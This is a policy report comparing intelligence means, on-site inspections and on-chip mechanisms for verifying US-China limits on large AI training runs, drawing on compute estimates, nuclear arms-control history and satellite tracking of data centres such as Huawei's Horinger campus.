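# Verifying a rival's AI development: intelligence, inspections and on-chip mechanisms compared

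## What rivals would verify, and the three routes

Verification of AI agreements means checking whether a state keeps its promises about how it develops or uses artificial intelligence. A rival state or an international body may do the checking. The main purpose is to detect violations, while punishing or stopping them is enforcement. Most proposals concern the United States and China, which have so far agreed on little that anyone would need to verify. In September 2026 they decided to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and scheduled a dialogue on AI for November (Wu, 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*). In November Presidents Trump and Xi agreed that humans should stay in charge of major military decisions involving AI, though neither side has explained how this would work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*).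 Neither commitment limits the size of the AI systems that either country may train.

A state that limits its own AI while its rival carries on may fall behind and still face the dangers it hoped to avoid. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Baker, Kulp and colleagues therefore expect that states may refuse limits if they cannot check that their rivals are complying. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (2026), Shih, Song and colleagues, a group of Chinese and Western authors, argue that verification could let the two countries cooperate on a wider range of risks.

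A simple agreement between two rival states could require each to declare every training run that uses more than 10^26 FLOP, and treat any undeclared run above that size as a violation. A training run is the long computation that produces an AI model from data, and a FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. The 10^26 threshold is lenient. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements, four of which name a compute threshold. Those four would ban training runs above limits of 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP, and three of them would monitor or license runs starting at thresholds of 10^22 to 10^25 FLOP. In this example, each state is both a prover, which shows its own compliance, and a verifier, which checks the other's.

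### Why computing leaves traces

An agreement could in principle restrict data, algorithms or finished models, but most proposals restrict computing power ("compute") because it is the only ingredient that takes up much physical space. According to the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, outsiders can detect large amounts of compute, suppliers can withhold it, inspectors can count it, and few companies make or own it. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, manufactures about 90% of the most advanced AI chips. Koopmanschap and Barten add that only three firms produce the high-bandwidth memory these chips need, and that a single Dutch firm, ASML, makes the machines that print their finest patterns.

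The chips then go into buildings with a recognisable look. *Methodology*, the guide to the research group Epoch AI's public catalogue of AI data centres, lists rows of cooling units outside or on the roof, a line of backup generators and a nearby electrical substation as features that together distinguish these buildings from warehouses and factories. AI development also involves many people, each of whom could become a whistleblower or a source for a foreign intelligence service. Baker and colleagues counted the contributors whom developers listed for some well-known models and found 287 for OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 for Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 for Google's Gemini. These counts exclude most of the staff who built and maintained the data centres.

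Software and model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, leave far less evidence. A model with a trillion weights at two bytes each takes up 2 terabytes, which fits on one of the eight data drives in a standard AI server. Anyone who holds the file can copy it without building anything, so a verifier has its best chance of catching a forbidden model during training. Baker and colleagues also considered tracking electricity or algorithms instead of compute, but electricity has too many other uses and algorithms take up too little space.

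Compute is only a proxy for what a model can do. As algorithms improve, developers reach the same capability with fewer operations, and Koopmanschap and Barten point out that the compute threshold must then fall to keep covering the same dangers. Verifiers would then have to detect smaller sites, which leave fainter traces.

### From chips to power and FLOP

The common unit for AI hardware is Nvidia's H100 chip. Other chips convert into "H100-equivalents" according to their peak speed.

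A chip count is easier to convert into power. NVIDIA sells the H100 in servers of eight, and each server draws at most 10.2 kilowatts, so a cluster of 100,000 chips needs 12,500 servers and draws at most 127.5 megawatts. SemiAnalysis, an industry research firm, breaks this down per chip into 700 watts for the H100 and about 575 watts for the processors, network cards and power supplies around it. Epoch AI's *Estimation* multiplies chip power by 1.82 and reaches the same total, but this isn't an independent check, because the multiplier comes from the same NVIDIA server.

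The 130 MW covers only the servers. Epoch AI estimates that switches, storage and management computers add about 14%, bringing the total to 145 MW, and SemiAnalysis gives about 150 MW for a cluster of this size. Cooling, lighting and electrical losses add 20 to 40% at peak, so the whole site needs about 175 to 205 MW. Koopmanschap and Barten use a rounder figure of 10 MW for 10,000 H100s, which is less than the 12.75 MW that the servers alone need.

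For training time, the starting point is the speed of the chip. NVIDIA's data sheet gives the H100 a peak of 1,979 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, but this assumes a shortcut called sparsity, which skips half the operations and which most training does not use. Without it the peak is about 990 trillion. Real training wastes much of that while chips wait for data, for each other or for repairs. If 40% of the peak does useful work, each chip delivers about 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second. The rest is division:

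- 10,000 chips × 4 × 10^14 = 4 × 10^18 FLOP per second
- 10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^18) = 2.5 × 10^7 seconds
- 2.5 × 10^7 ÷ 86,400 seconds per day = 289 days, or about 290

That is the slow case. According to Epoch AI, most of the largest training runs now use 8-bit numbers, which the H100 handles twice as fast. SemiAnalysis estimates that 100,000 H100s working in 8-bit could perform about 6 × 10^26 useful FLOP in 100 days, or about 7 × 10^14 per chip per second. At that rate, 10,000 chips reach the threshold in about 165 days. The next table applies both rates to clusters of three sizes. Its rack counts assume four servers per rack, the usual density in NVIDIA's *Electrical Specifications*.

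| H100 chips | Server power | Whole site at peak | Racks | Days to 10^26 FLOP, 16-bit | Days to 10^26 FLOP, 8-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.3 MW | 1.7–2 MW | about 31 | 2,900 | 1,650 |
| 10,000 | 13 MW | 17–20 MW | about 310 | 290 | 165 |
| 100,000 | 130 MW | 175–205 MW | about 3,100 | 29 | 17 |

A state that wants to hide a training run can therefore use fewer chips for longer. With 1,000 chips it would need four and a half to eight years, by which time the model would be obsolete. With 10,000 it would need five to ten months, in a building that draws as much power as a mid-sized factory. The number of chips hardly changes the total energy used. At full rated power, the computing equipment uses about 100 gigawatt-hours for a 16-bit run of 10^26 FLOP.

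The largest sites would need far less time. Epoch AI puts the largest known site by compute, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Memphis, at 1.11 million H100-equivalents. Even at the slower rate, a site of that capacity would pass 10^26 FLOP in 2.6 days. A yearly inspection that found nothing amiss would reveal little about the other 364 days, so the verifier needs some continuous record of what large sites do.

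Power readings are also a less precise guide to computing capacity for newer hardware. Colossus 2 has 946 MW of power for its computing equipment, or about 0.85 kW per H100-equivalent, compared with roughly 1.45 kW for actual H100s. Amazon's site in New Carlisle, Indiana, which uses different chips, needs about 1.27 kW. A building that can supply 100 MW to its computers might therefore hold 70,000 H100-equivalents or nearly 120,000, depending on its chips. Estimates from an electricity meter are even less certain, because average consumption is 60 to 80% of capacity.

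### Four things to check

Baker and colleagues divide verification into four tasks, two about declared compute and two about undeclared. Suppose one of the two states declares a run of 3 × 10^26 FLOP at a data centre it has reported.

1. **Confirm that the declared work took place as claimed.** The state might describe a harmless run and use the chips for a different one. To test this, the verifier needs evidence about the data, the code and the resulting model.
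2. **Confirm that the declared work meets the rules.** In the example agreement this is almost no work, because any declared run is legal. It would grow if the two states added conditions, such as a test of whether the model helps people build weapons of mass destruction.
3. **Account for all use of known data centres.** A site that claims to spend its time answering customers' questions could train a model with part of its capacity.
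4. **Rule out hidden data centres.** This covers secret buildings, extra racks in a known building, and large collections of chips that one owner has scattered over many places.

A verifier that completes all four tasks has covered every place a large violation could occur. But a cheat will choose the task where detection is least likely, so a regime that would catch 90% of violations in three of the tasks and 30% in the fourth will in practice catch only 30%. Baker and colleagues note one exception to this rule of thumb. A state could break the limit without a large violation in any one place by carrying out 6 × 10^25 FLOP of a run in a hidden cluster and another 6 × 10^25 on hours skimmed from a declared one. They therefore propose a margin, with the verifier looking for violations of half the agreed size in each task.

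The first two tasks are politically difficult because a full declaration includes model weights, training data and code, which are an AI company's most valuable secrets. Baker and colleagues therefore assume that the verifier will run its tests through technology that reveals the result and little else. The location and size of data centres are less sensitive, so the fourth task exposes fewer of the prover's secrets, though it may be the hardest for the verifier.

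Koopmanschap and Barten instead separate the chips that already exist from those not yet made, which helps with that fourth task. If a verifier can follow every new chip from the factory to a monitored site, it needs to search only for chips that went missing before the agreement began.

### Three routes and the permission each needs

In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) describe ten verification methods and sort them into three categories by whose consent each method requires. This report uses those categories as its three routes.

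A verifier can generally use intelligence means without the consent of the state under suspicion. Wasil and colleagues list five: satellite and aerial imaging, whistleblowers, energy monitoring, customs data and financial intelligence. They call these "national technical means", but that arms control term traditionally refers to a state's own satellites and signals interception, so "intelligence means" fits the wider set better. Satellites can pass over any country, but aircraft need access to its airspace, and obtaining electricity records requires either the utility's cooperation or a spy. Whistleblowers can come forward unasked, but the stronger programmes that Baker and colleagues describe, in which staff regularly meet the verifier in private, need the host government's cooperation.

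On-site inspections need the consent of the inspected state, which can withdraw it. Inspectors could visit data centres to count chips and read activity logs, and chip factories to check how many chips they ship and of what kind. They could also visit AI developers to question staff and examine code. Inspectors could make routine visits or be stationed at a site permanently. Like the Chemical Weapons Convention, an agreement could also allow challenge inspections, which take place at short notice when one state suspects another of a violation.

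On-chip mechanisms need the agreement of the countries and companies that make advanced chips. Wasil and colleagues name two kinds, functions that report where a chip is and functions that signal a forbidden use. Consent is needed mostly at the design stage, and the verifier then needs fewer visits. But such an agreement does not by itself cover the millions of chips already in use. Who makes the chips also matters between rivals. Baker and colleagues point out that a verifier may distrust the designer and the manufacturer, and would want to examine both the design and samples of the chips.

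Off-chip devices, such as taps on the cables between chips or meters on their power supply, do not fit perfectly into any of the three categories. Baker and colleagues put them in a separate class because they can come from a supplier that both sides have vetted, whereas on-chip verification relies on the same chip to do the work and report on it accurately. In terms of the permission they require, however, they belong with inspections, because someone has to enter the building, attach the device and return to check its seals, while the chip factory does not have to change anything. The UN Scientific Advisory Board notes that a meter added to existing hardware can record energy use and communication patterns but cannot attest to what happens inside the computation, which a new generation of chips might be able to do. A function that the manufacturer builds into a chip, or seals to it in the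 factory, counts as on-chip.

The routes can partly replace each other. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2025), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), write that chips can be located either by inspectors who count them on site or by remote reports from the chips themselves. Inspectors could start almost at once but need access to the buildings. Remote reports spare the owner these visits but need better protection against tampering than current chips have. Scher and Thiergart conclude that physical access can often substitute for technology that is not ready, if governments want an agreement badly enough to grant that access. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack and colleagues (2025) start from pessimistic assumptions and reach a compatible conclusion, that states could verify some agreements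 with existing hardware but would need to invest heavily in new equipment to verify others.

Few authors back one route alone. Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared, seven include on-site inspectors, six include satellites, and four include verification functions in the chip; those four use all three routes. The proposal without inspectors, by the physicist Anthony Aguirre, relies on hardware limits, licences and a register of chips. Some studies cover only one route, as *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) does with hardware, but they present it as a technical foundation for agreements. Wasil and colleagues argue for combining routes by comparing them to stacked slices of Swiss cheese, where each slice covers holes in the next. Satellites can reveal a building but not what its computers do, which inspectors can examine only once someone has found the building.

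## What past arms control shows about satellites and inspectors

Since the 1960s, governments have divided the work of verifying arms control, mostly for nuclear weapons, between satellites and inspectors. Satellites were sometimes enough. When they were not, states had to admit their rivals' inspectors, and several negotiations failed because one side refused.

### The 1963 test ban

In the early 1960s the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union negotiated over a ban on all nuclear tests. Each side could detect explosions in the air or the ocean from outside the other's borders, but seismometers could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake. The United States therefore wanted inspectors to visit the sites of suspicious tremors. According to Time's *Test Ban Chronology*, the United States suggested 20 visits a year in 1960 and had come down to seven by February 1963,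 while the Soviet Union offered two or three. The State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII* records that the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev considered more than three visits tantamount to spying. He also offered two or three automatic seismic stations, but President Kennedy replied that his scientists would need many more.

In July 1963 Khrushchev withdrew the offer of inspections, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note* on the talks. The three governments settled for a treaty that banned tests only in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Leaving underground tests legal removed the need for inspectors. The United States began preparing more powerful underground tests that August.

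Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, an essay on AI verification, points out that no technical expert had worked out either number of inspections. Three and seven were political judgements about how much uncertainty each government would accept. Seismology was improving while they argued, but the United States did not go below seven. The Harvard Crimson's *Towards a Test Ban* reported at the time that the Americans were worried about tests below five kilotons, and that better instruments had made the demand for inspections look unwarranted.

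### What satellites could verify alone

In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union discussed a freeze on long-range missiles. The Soviet Union used the same rockets and launch pads for its missiles and its space programme, so the United States asked to inspect both missile and space sites. The Soviet Union refused and the talks failed. Eight years later the SALT I agreement limited the same class of missiles without inspectors.

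Political scientists disagree about what had changed. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) credits better satellites. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) argues that the rockets had changed. The Soviet Union had moved its missiles into hardened silos, while its space rockets grew larger and stayed at well-known launch sites. By 1971, American analysts could easily tell the two apart. The disagreement matters for AI because sharper images would not help a verifier if permitted and forbidden work took place in identical buildings.

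Large warships had been similarly easy to watch. The naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 limited them without inspections, because shipyards built them in the open over several years and spies or newspapers soon reported any new hull. A large data centre also goes up in the open, but an AI treaty would forbid a training run inside it, and a run on 100,000 chips can take less than a month.

SALT I and the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, both signed in 1972, made satellite observation legitimate. Each side promised not to interfere with the other's national technical means of verification, such as satellites, and not to hide its forces from them. New START, the last treaty to limit American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, repeated the promise not to interfere. It expired in February 2026. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Nukes Without Limits?* warns that if an early-warning satellite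 now goes blind, analysts could suspect that an attack is under way. An AI agreement could copy both promises, for instance by forbidding owners to disguise a data centre's cooling equipment.

### Inspectors at missile sites

Some missiles were too small and mobile for satellites to follow. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 eliminated American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, many of which were on mobile launchers that could move at night. The United States first proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere", but later decided it could not accept such inspections itself, because Soviet inspectors might learn about its stealth technology, radar and industrial processes.

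According to Coe and Vaynman, the United States solved this problem by asking to monitor only one missile factory and devising a sensor that could tell whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of the others. *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari) reports that thirty American inspectors lived beside the Soviet factory at Votkinsk for thirteen years and watched every truck that left. Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah.

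The START treaty of 1991 limited long-range weapons and kept the monitors at Votkinsk. It assigned a fixed number of warheads to each launcher, so counting the launchers gave an upper limit on the warheads. New START, which took effect in 2011, instead limited each side to 1,550 warheads actually deployed, and the two governments exchanged lists of how many warheads each missile carried. Americans no longer monitored the factory gate, but according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Verification of New START*, Russia had to give 48 hours' notice before a missile left so that satellites could watch.

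Under New START, each side could carry out 18 inspections a year, ten of Type One and eight of Type Two, according to the table in *New START Treaty Inspection Activities Treaty Year Two*. In a Type One inspection, the inspectors chose one missile at short notice and checked whether it carried the declared number of warheads. The United States and Russia each used all 18 inspections in 2011.

Ten missiles a year is a small sample, but a state would have had to overload many of its missiles to gain a real advantage. If one missile in ten carried extra warheads, ten random inspections would have about a 65% chance (1 − 0.9^10) of finding at least one. If only one in a hundred did, the chance would be about 10%, but the cheating would hardly matter. Sampling would protect an AI agreement less well, because one forbidden training run in one building could be the entire violation.

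The end of inspections under New START shows what they had added to satellites. Both sides stopped the visits in 2020 because of Covid-19. Russia refused to resume them in 2022 and suspended the treaty in February 2023, citing American support for Ukraine, according to NTI, an American non-profit group. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that the United States, relying on intelligence, could no longer verify the number of Russian warheads precisely, but judged that Russia was probably under the limit at the end of 2022 and that any earlier excess was not militarily significant. In its *2024 New START Treaty Implementation Report* (2025), the State Department could not certify that Russia was complying, and the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* quotes an assessment that Russia may have slightly exceeded the warhead limit during parts of 2024.

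So satellites and other intelligence could still rule out a large violation for some time, but not a small one. Michael Elliott, who represented the US Joint Chiefs of Staff in the New START negotiations, told the Council on Foreign Relations that without inspections the range of estimates would widen further and commanders would probably ask for more weapons. Inspections may return, since President Trump said in November 2026 that they could take place in the United States, Russia and China as part of cuts to nuclear arsenals, according to Vedomosti's *Трамп не исключил инспекций ядерных арсеналов в США, России и Китае* (2026).

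### Nuclear, chemical and biological industries

Nuclear power is a closer parallel to AI than missile production is, because missile factories make few civilian goods, while the plants that make reactor fuel can also make material for bombs. An American official argued in 1967 that outsiders could often locate nuclear facilities, but that what went on inside them was "usually impossible to determine without inspection". The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 gave the job of inspecting them to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which now carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year at more than 1,300 facilities.

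*Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) describes how the International Atomic Energy Agency compares a state's reports with its inspectors' findings and with other sources, such as news, scientific papers and information from other governments. Each facility lists all its nuclear material by type, quantity, form and location, and the agency compares the list with its own measurements to check whether anything is missing. Data centres could submit similar lists of chips, but Krawec rates this as hard to achieve soon because no international body has the power to demand them.

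IAEA inspections failed in Iraq before the Gulf War of 1991. Inspectors checked the material that Iraq had declared, while Iraq ran a secret programme that came very close to producing a nuclear weapon. American intelligence also missed how far the programme had got. After the war the United Nations created a special inspectorate, UNSCOM, and gave it much wider access. Even then Iraq hid most of its biological weapons programme until Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected after a family dispute. In 1997 the IAEA approved the Additional Protocol, under which states report more of their nuclear activities and inspectors can visit places beyond the declared facilities. An AI agreement that covered only declared data centres would have the same weakness as the early inspections in Iraq.

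American officials later made the opposite error. Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996, but it kept obstructing inspectors' visits to presidential palaces and to the office in charge of Saddam's personal security. The officials took this as a sign of hidden weapons. Recordings of Saddam's meetings, which Coe and Vaynman cite, suggest he feared that inspections would help his enemies overthrow him. The fear was reasonable, since the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with coup plotters. The United States invaded in 2003 and found no such weapons.

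The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has about 100 inspectors and lets any member demand a challenge inspection. Andersson Sundén and colleagues write that states have not used this right against suspects backed by a great power, though they give no figures. In an agreement between two great powers, any suspect would itself be a great power, and so in at least as strong a position. The researchers therefore propose that unusual computing activity should trigger an inspection automatically, so that no government has to make the accusation.

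The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectorate. Inspection is difficult partly because a fermenter can produce beer, vaccines or biological weapons, and the plant around it may contain trade secrets unrelated to weapons. Daley adds that talks on an inspection system also broke down over biodefence and export controls.

### Patterns across 33 treaties

Andersson Sundén and colleagues looked for patterns in 99 compliance mechanisms from 33 treaties concluded between 1959 and 2015. The mechanisms are recorded in a database at the Alva Myrdal Centre, an arms control research centre at Uppsala University. The analysis came out of a two-day research event in April 2026 with about 60 participants. The researchers sorted inspectors into three groups: those the parties send to each other, those from a new organisation the treaty creates, and those the parties borrow from an existing organisation.

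Bilateral treaties used the parties' own inspectors 95% of the time and an organisation's inspectors 5% of the time. Multilateral treaties used an organisation's inspectors 47% of the time. All ten clauses against interfering with national technical means, such as satellites, and all seven bans on concealment came from bilateral treaties. International inspectorates used remote monitoring, such as cameras and seals, eight to nine times as often as inspectors sent by one state to another did.

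These figures suggest that two rivals should inspect each other and promise not to interfere with each other's satellites. The authors favour a new international organisation because they have a multilateral AI treaty in mind. But the figures count what treaties provided for, so they cannot show which mechanisms caught cheats. The database also covers only signed treaties, so it leaves out failures such as the 1964 missile freeze. The authors' examples of non-interference clauses, in the ABM, SALT I, INF and START treaties, all come from agreements between Washington and Moscow, so they reflect the habits of one relationship more than they provide independent evidence.

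Verifying AI also differs from verifying older weapons in expert pay and the pace of technical change. IAEA and chemical weapons inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI developers may earn $500,000 to $3 million. Chemical inspection rules from 1997 still largely work, but AI changes every 6 to 24 months, and the rules for inspecting it would have to keep up.

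### Why access that reassures also exposes secrets

Coe and Vaynman ask why states so seldom agree to limit arms when both sides would save money by doing so. A state could remove its rival's fear of cheating by letting the rival look anywhere. They argue that states refuse because the rival would also learn things that would help it in a war or an arms race.

They set this out in a model with one state that might arm and another that monitors it. If the future counts as much as the present, the first state has no reason to cheat in secret as long as

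[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λ × G − k

Here λ is the chance that secret arming succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that the rival detects an attempt that has not yet succeeded. S is the reward for compliance that a cheat would lose, G is the gain from the new weapons, and k is the effort and resources the attempt takes. Suppose S is 1, G is 5 and k is 0.1. If λ is 0.1, the rival needs to detect a third of the attempts that have not yet succeeded. If λ doubles to 0.2, it needs to detect about 88% of them. AI makes this condition hard to meet, because a large cluster can finish a forbidden training run in weeks and the gain might be large.

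Inspectors raise τ, but they also collect other information. If that information is valuable enough, the monitoring state will do better by attacking or building up its own forces than by keeping the agreement. The inspected state therefore limits access, but detecting cheating requires a minimum amount of it. If that minimum exceeds the limit, no agreement is possible. In the model, if inspections revealed only whether the state was complying, an agreement would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat.

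There is good historical evidence that states resist inspections to protect secrets, though it depends on what officials said and wrote. In the 1930s the British Admiralty opposed inspections because they would reveal how low its stocks of war material had fallen. A state whose AI chips were fewer or less reliable than its rival believed might object for the same reason. But governments can also exaggerate the danger of inspections. In the 1980s Soviet political leaders concluded that their generals were resisting inspections mainly to hide waste and incompetence, and they then accepted the INF Treaty.

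### Where AI data centres fit

Vaynman and Volpe use two variables to predict when the conflict between detection and secrecy will be severe. The first is how easily an observer can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones, which determines how much monitoring a verifier needs. The second is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology, which determines how much else an inspector would see. They applied both variables to 24 weapons technologies, some of which changed category over time.

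| | Few other uses | Many other uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell apart** | Long-range missiles since 1970: limits that satellites could verify | Warships and aircraft: limits with intelligence means or restricted inspections |
| **Hard to tell apart** | Nuclear material: limits with intrusive inspections | Cyber weapons, drones, biotechnology since 1953, space technology since 1970: almost no limits |

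Vaynman and Volpe found only one arms control agreement, the Biological Weapons Convention, for technologies whose military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart and whose inspection could expose other secrets. Talks on anti-satellite weapons, which raise the same problems, failed three times between 1978 and 1989, partly because a spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also destroy it. The United States wanted inspections in principle but feared what they would reveal about its own satellites. Vaynman and Volpe put AI in the same category and expect attempts to limit its military uses to fail.

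Their forecast applies less directly to limits on compute because it concerns military AI systems, whose purpose is visible only in their code, and their sample leaves out components such as microprocessors. It is fairly easy to recognise a building that houses an AI cluster, but harder to tell what the cluster is being used for. Inspecting it would also expose sensitive information. Daley notes that one cluster may serve companies, intelligence agencies and the armed forces, and that a monitor who checked the size of a training run could learn how quickly the state can mobilise its computing power and where the bottlenecks are. Finding data centres is therefore similar to finding missile silos, but checking how they are used is closer to monitoring biotechnology.

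An agreement can make the second task easier by covering work regardless of its purpose. Coe and Vaynman point out that governments between the wars could have made limits on mechanised forces easier to verify by banning all motor vehicles, including civilian ones, but the economic loss might have been too great. A limit on every training run above 10^26 FLOP works the same way. The verifier does not have to determine whether a run is military, but the limit also restricts civilian developers. The verifier must still distinguish a large training run from other work in the same building.

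The sensor at the missile factory suggests how inspectors might do this without learning too much. Daley calls the requirement "filterability", meaning that the equipment should separate evidence of compliance from everything else, and the inspected state should be able to check what its rival collected and kept. It is still a conjecture that this would work for AI data centres against a hostile government. Even a short report on chip use, combined with satellite images, electricity records and job advertisements, might reveal a laboratory's schedule. The inspected state must also consider what future AI systems could infer from data its rival has stored.

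### Who decides what is adequate

Paul Nitze, a senior American arms negotiator, proposed that a verifier should detect any "militarily significant" violation early enough to respond and deny the other side the benefit (quoted in Mittelsteadt 2021, *AI Verification*). New START still met this standard passably at the end of 2022, even though inspections had already stopped. An AI agreement would leave less time to detect a violation and respond. Daley argues that if the verifier discovers a forbidden training run only after the developer has finished and copied the model, the discovery comes too late to serve as a warning.

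Someone must also decide which violations are significant. Daley draws on a history of nuclear verification by the political scientist Nancy Gallagher, who found that technical evidence narrowed this argument but never settled it. During the test-ban debate, for example, opponents pointed out that a state could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. Nobody knew how practical this was, so opponents assumed the conditions that made it easiest, while supporters stressed the difficulty and the risk of getting caught. Daley expects similar arguments over how small a hidden training run the verifier must be able to find. Fear of spying makes these arguments harder to resolve because it limits inspectors' access, which leaves doubt about compliance. Domestic opponents then use that doubt to demand more access, which increases the fear of spying.

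Detection may also fail to stop a violation. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank sceptical of arms control, argues that Washington is usually reluctant to act on violations because it wants to protect the agreement. The New START record only partly supports this. The United States publicly accused Russia of violating the treaty in January 2023, but Russia still did not readmit the inspectors.

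### If one side expects a lasting lead

Daley's most serious objection is that only the country behind in AI may have a reason to want monitoring. Some nuclear treaties rested partly on parity, because each side could destroy the other and neither expected that to change. AI might offer no such balance. If a large enough lead becomes permanent and decisive, the leader gains by keeping its progress secret. Daley therefore considers even an agreement to warn each other of large training runs plausible only while neither side expects a small lead to become a lasting monopoly.

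A country that leads in AI might still accept limits, for two reasons. In Coe and Vaynman's model, the side that would gain from arming can accept a limit if its rival offers enough in return, so a country that is behind in AI might secure restraint by making concessions elsewhere, though it is doubtful that any concession could match a permanent advantage. Countries have also had motives for arms control other than parity. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (Maurer 2018) shows that the Nixon administration negotiated the ABM Treaty to gain an advantage as well as to reduce arms and make war less likely. A leader in AI might likewise accept limits that slowed its rival more than itself, but the rival would have to accept them too. Neither reason is enough if the leader is confident that it can win outright.

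Governments can develop verification methods before they agree on limits. Daley cites the Group of Scientific Experts, which spent two decades developing and testing ways to verify a complete nuclear test ban. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 later adopted many of the group's ideas, and its monitoring network now has 337 facilities. AI verification would need much shorter testing cycles, and Daley suggests that national or unofficial exercises could begin without a treaty.

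## What outside observers can already see of AI data centres and chips

Civilian researchers already track AI development from outside. Epoch AI catalogues AI data centres using commercial satellite images, permits and company statements, without secret intelligence or any right to enter the sites. The catalogue now lists 99 data centres with a combined 15.7 gigawatts of capacity for computing equipment. An intelligence agency could repeat this work and add its own satellites, informants and intercepted messages, so the catalogue is a lower bound on what such an agency can find today. This bound applies only to owners who are not hiding their data centres, because many companies in the catalogue announce their projects and apply for permits, and a state breaking an agreement would avoid doing either.

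### How Epoch AI finds and sizes a data centre

A search for a data centre usually starts with a news story, a company announcement or a social media post. For example, Epoch AI first learned from the New York Times that Amazon had data centres in Mississippi. Its researchers knew that some were in Madison County, so they looked through satellite images for freshly cleared land and matched the buildings there with an Amazon data centre they had already identified in Indiana. They also find sites by accident. While looking for one of Meta's buildings in an Ohio business park, they came across others that belonged to Amazon and Microsoft.

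The researchers then look for documents such as air quality permits, which American data centres normally need because their diesel backup generators pollute the air. The permit lists the number and capacity of the generators, and the application may include blueprints, the address and the owner's name. Backup capacity often matches the site's peak power use, though at some of the largest sites it is much lower. Many other countries publish less of this information.

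Satellite images show how much of the plan the owner has built. The European Sentinel-2 satellite provides frequent, free images with pixels ten metres wide, which are good enough to date when land was cleared and roofs were built. To count the fans on a cooling unit, the researchers buy images with pixels of 30 centimetres or less. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* gives prices from about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometre. Even at the lowest price, photographing all 9.6 million square kilometres of China once would cost about $144 million. A government could afford that, but a research group has to know roughly where to look before it buys images.

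The fans matter because almost all the electricity that chips use turns into heat. Epoch AI took the specifications of hundreds of cooling products and worked out how much heat a unit can remove, given its type, its size and the number and diameter of its fans. Two divisions then lead from the cooling equipment to the chips:

- Power for computing equipment = capacity of one cooling unit × number of units ÷ an allowance for heat from other sources, such as power supplies and lighting
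- Number of chips = power for computing equipment ÷ power per chip, including its share of the servers and network

Researchers counted seven cooling towers, each with two 5.5-metre fans, at a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, and their model gave a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW. A permit for the site lists a water flow of 144,480 gallons a minute, which corresponds to about 212 MW under standard industry conversions.

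Most estimates will be less accurate than this. A cooling unit can remove between half and twice as much heat as the model predicts, depending on how the owner runs it. Epoch AI compared some of the model's results with another figure, such as a known number of chips. The results were between 77% and 118% of that figure, but Epoch AI had partly tuned the model on these same cases. It expects 80% of its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so a site estimated at 100 MW would usually have between 71 and 140 MW.

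Observers can also mistake one type of equipment for another. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, they mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. Amazon's standard data centre has no obvious fans outside, yet it can hold tens of thousands of the company's own AI chips.

Comparing several independent sources helps to catch such errors. For the OpenAI site in Abilene, Texas, Epoch AI had six estimates of each building's power, ranging from 139 to 190 MW, and settled on 147 MW. Satellite images can also show that an owner's account is wrong. In April 2025 the Emirati company Khazna announced that the steel structures of its data centre in Ajman were complete, but the Federation of American Scientists found that a satellite image from earlier that month showed unfinished foundations. The steel was only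 nearing completion in August.

Outside observers caught a violation at xAI's Colossus data centre in Memphis. The company had permission for 15 temporary gas turbines, but aerial photographs showed 35 by April 2025. After public complaints, xAI began to remove the extra turbines, and a satellite image from October showed 12, within a new permit for 15. This limit was unusually easy to check because turbines stand outdoors and can be counted from above.

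### Huawei's site at Horinger

*What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, November 2026) applied these methods to one of China's largest AI data centres. Huawei, the country's leading designer of AI chips, built the campus at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. It has three zones of nearly identical three-storey buildings. Those in the northern zone have far fewer cooling towers, so the researchers judged them unlikely to hold powerful AI chips. That left four apparently complete buildings with dense cooling equipment, enough for 286 MW of computing.

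The researchers then tried to work out which buildings were running. One image showed what looked like water vapour above a cooling tower. In others, the fans had coloured ghost images because the satellite records each colour at a slightly different moment and the blades move in between. By August 2026, three of the four buildings showed such signs.

Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) also allows for empty racks by applying the area's reported occupancy rate of about 76%. This lowers the power figure for the four buildings from 286 MW to 216 MW, and for the three that are running to 170 MW. To work out which chips use this power, Cottier and Bye looked at what Huawei was selling four months before each building opened. They estimated about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B, together equivalent to about 81,000 H100s (90% confidence interval 36,000 to 141,000).

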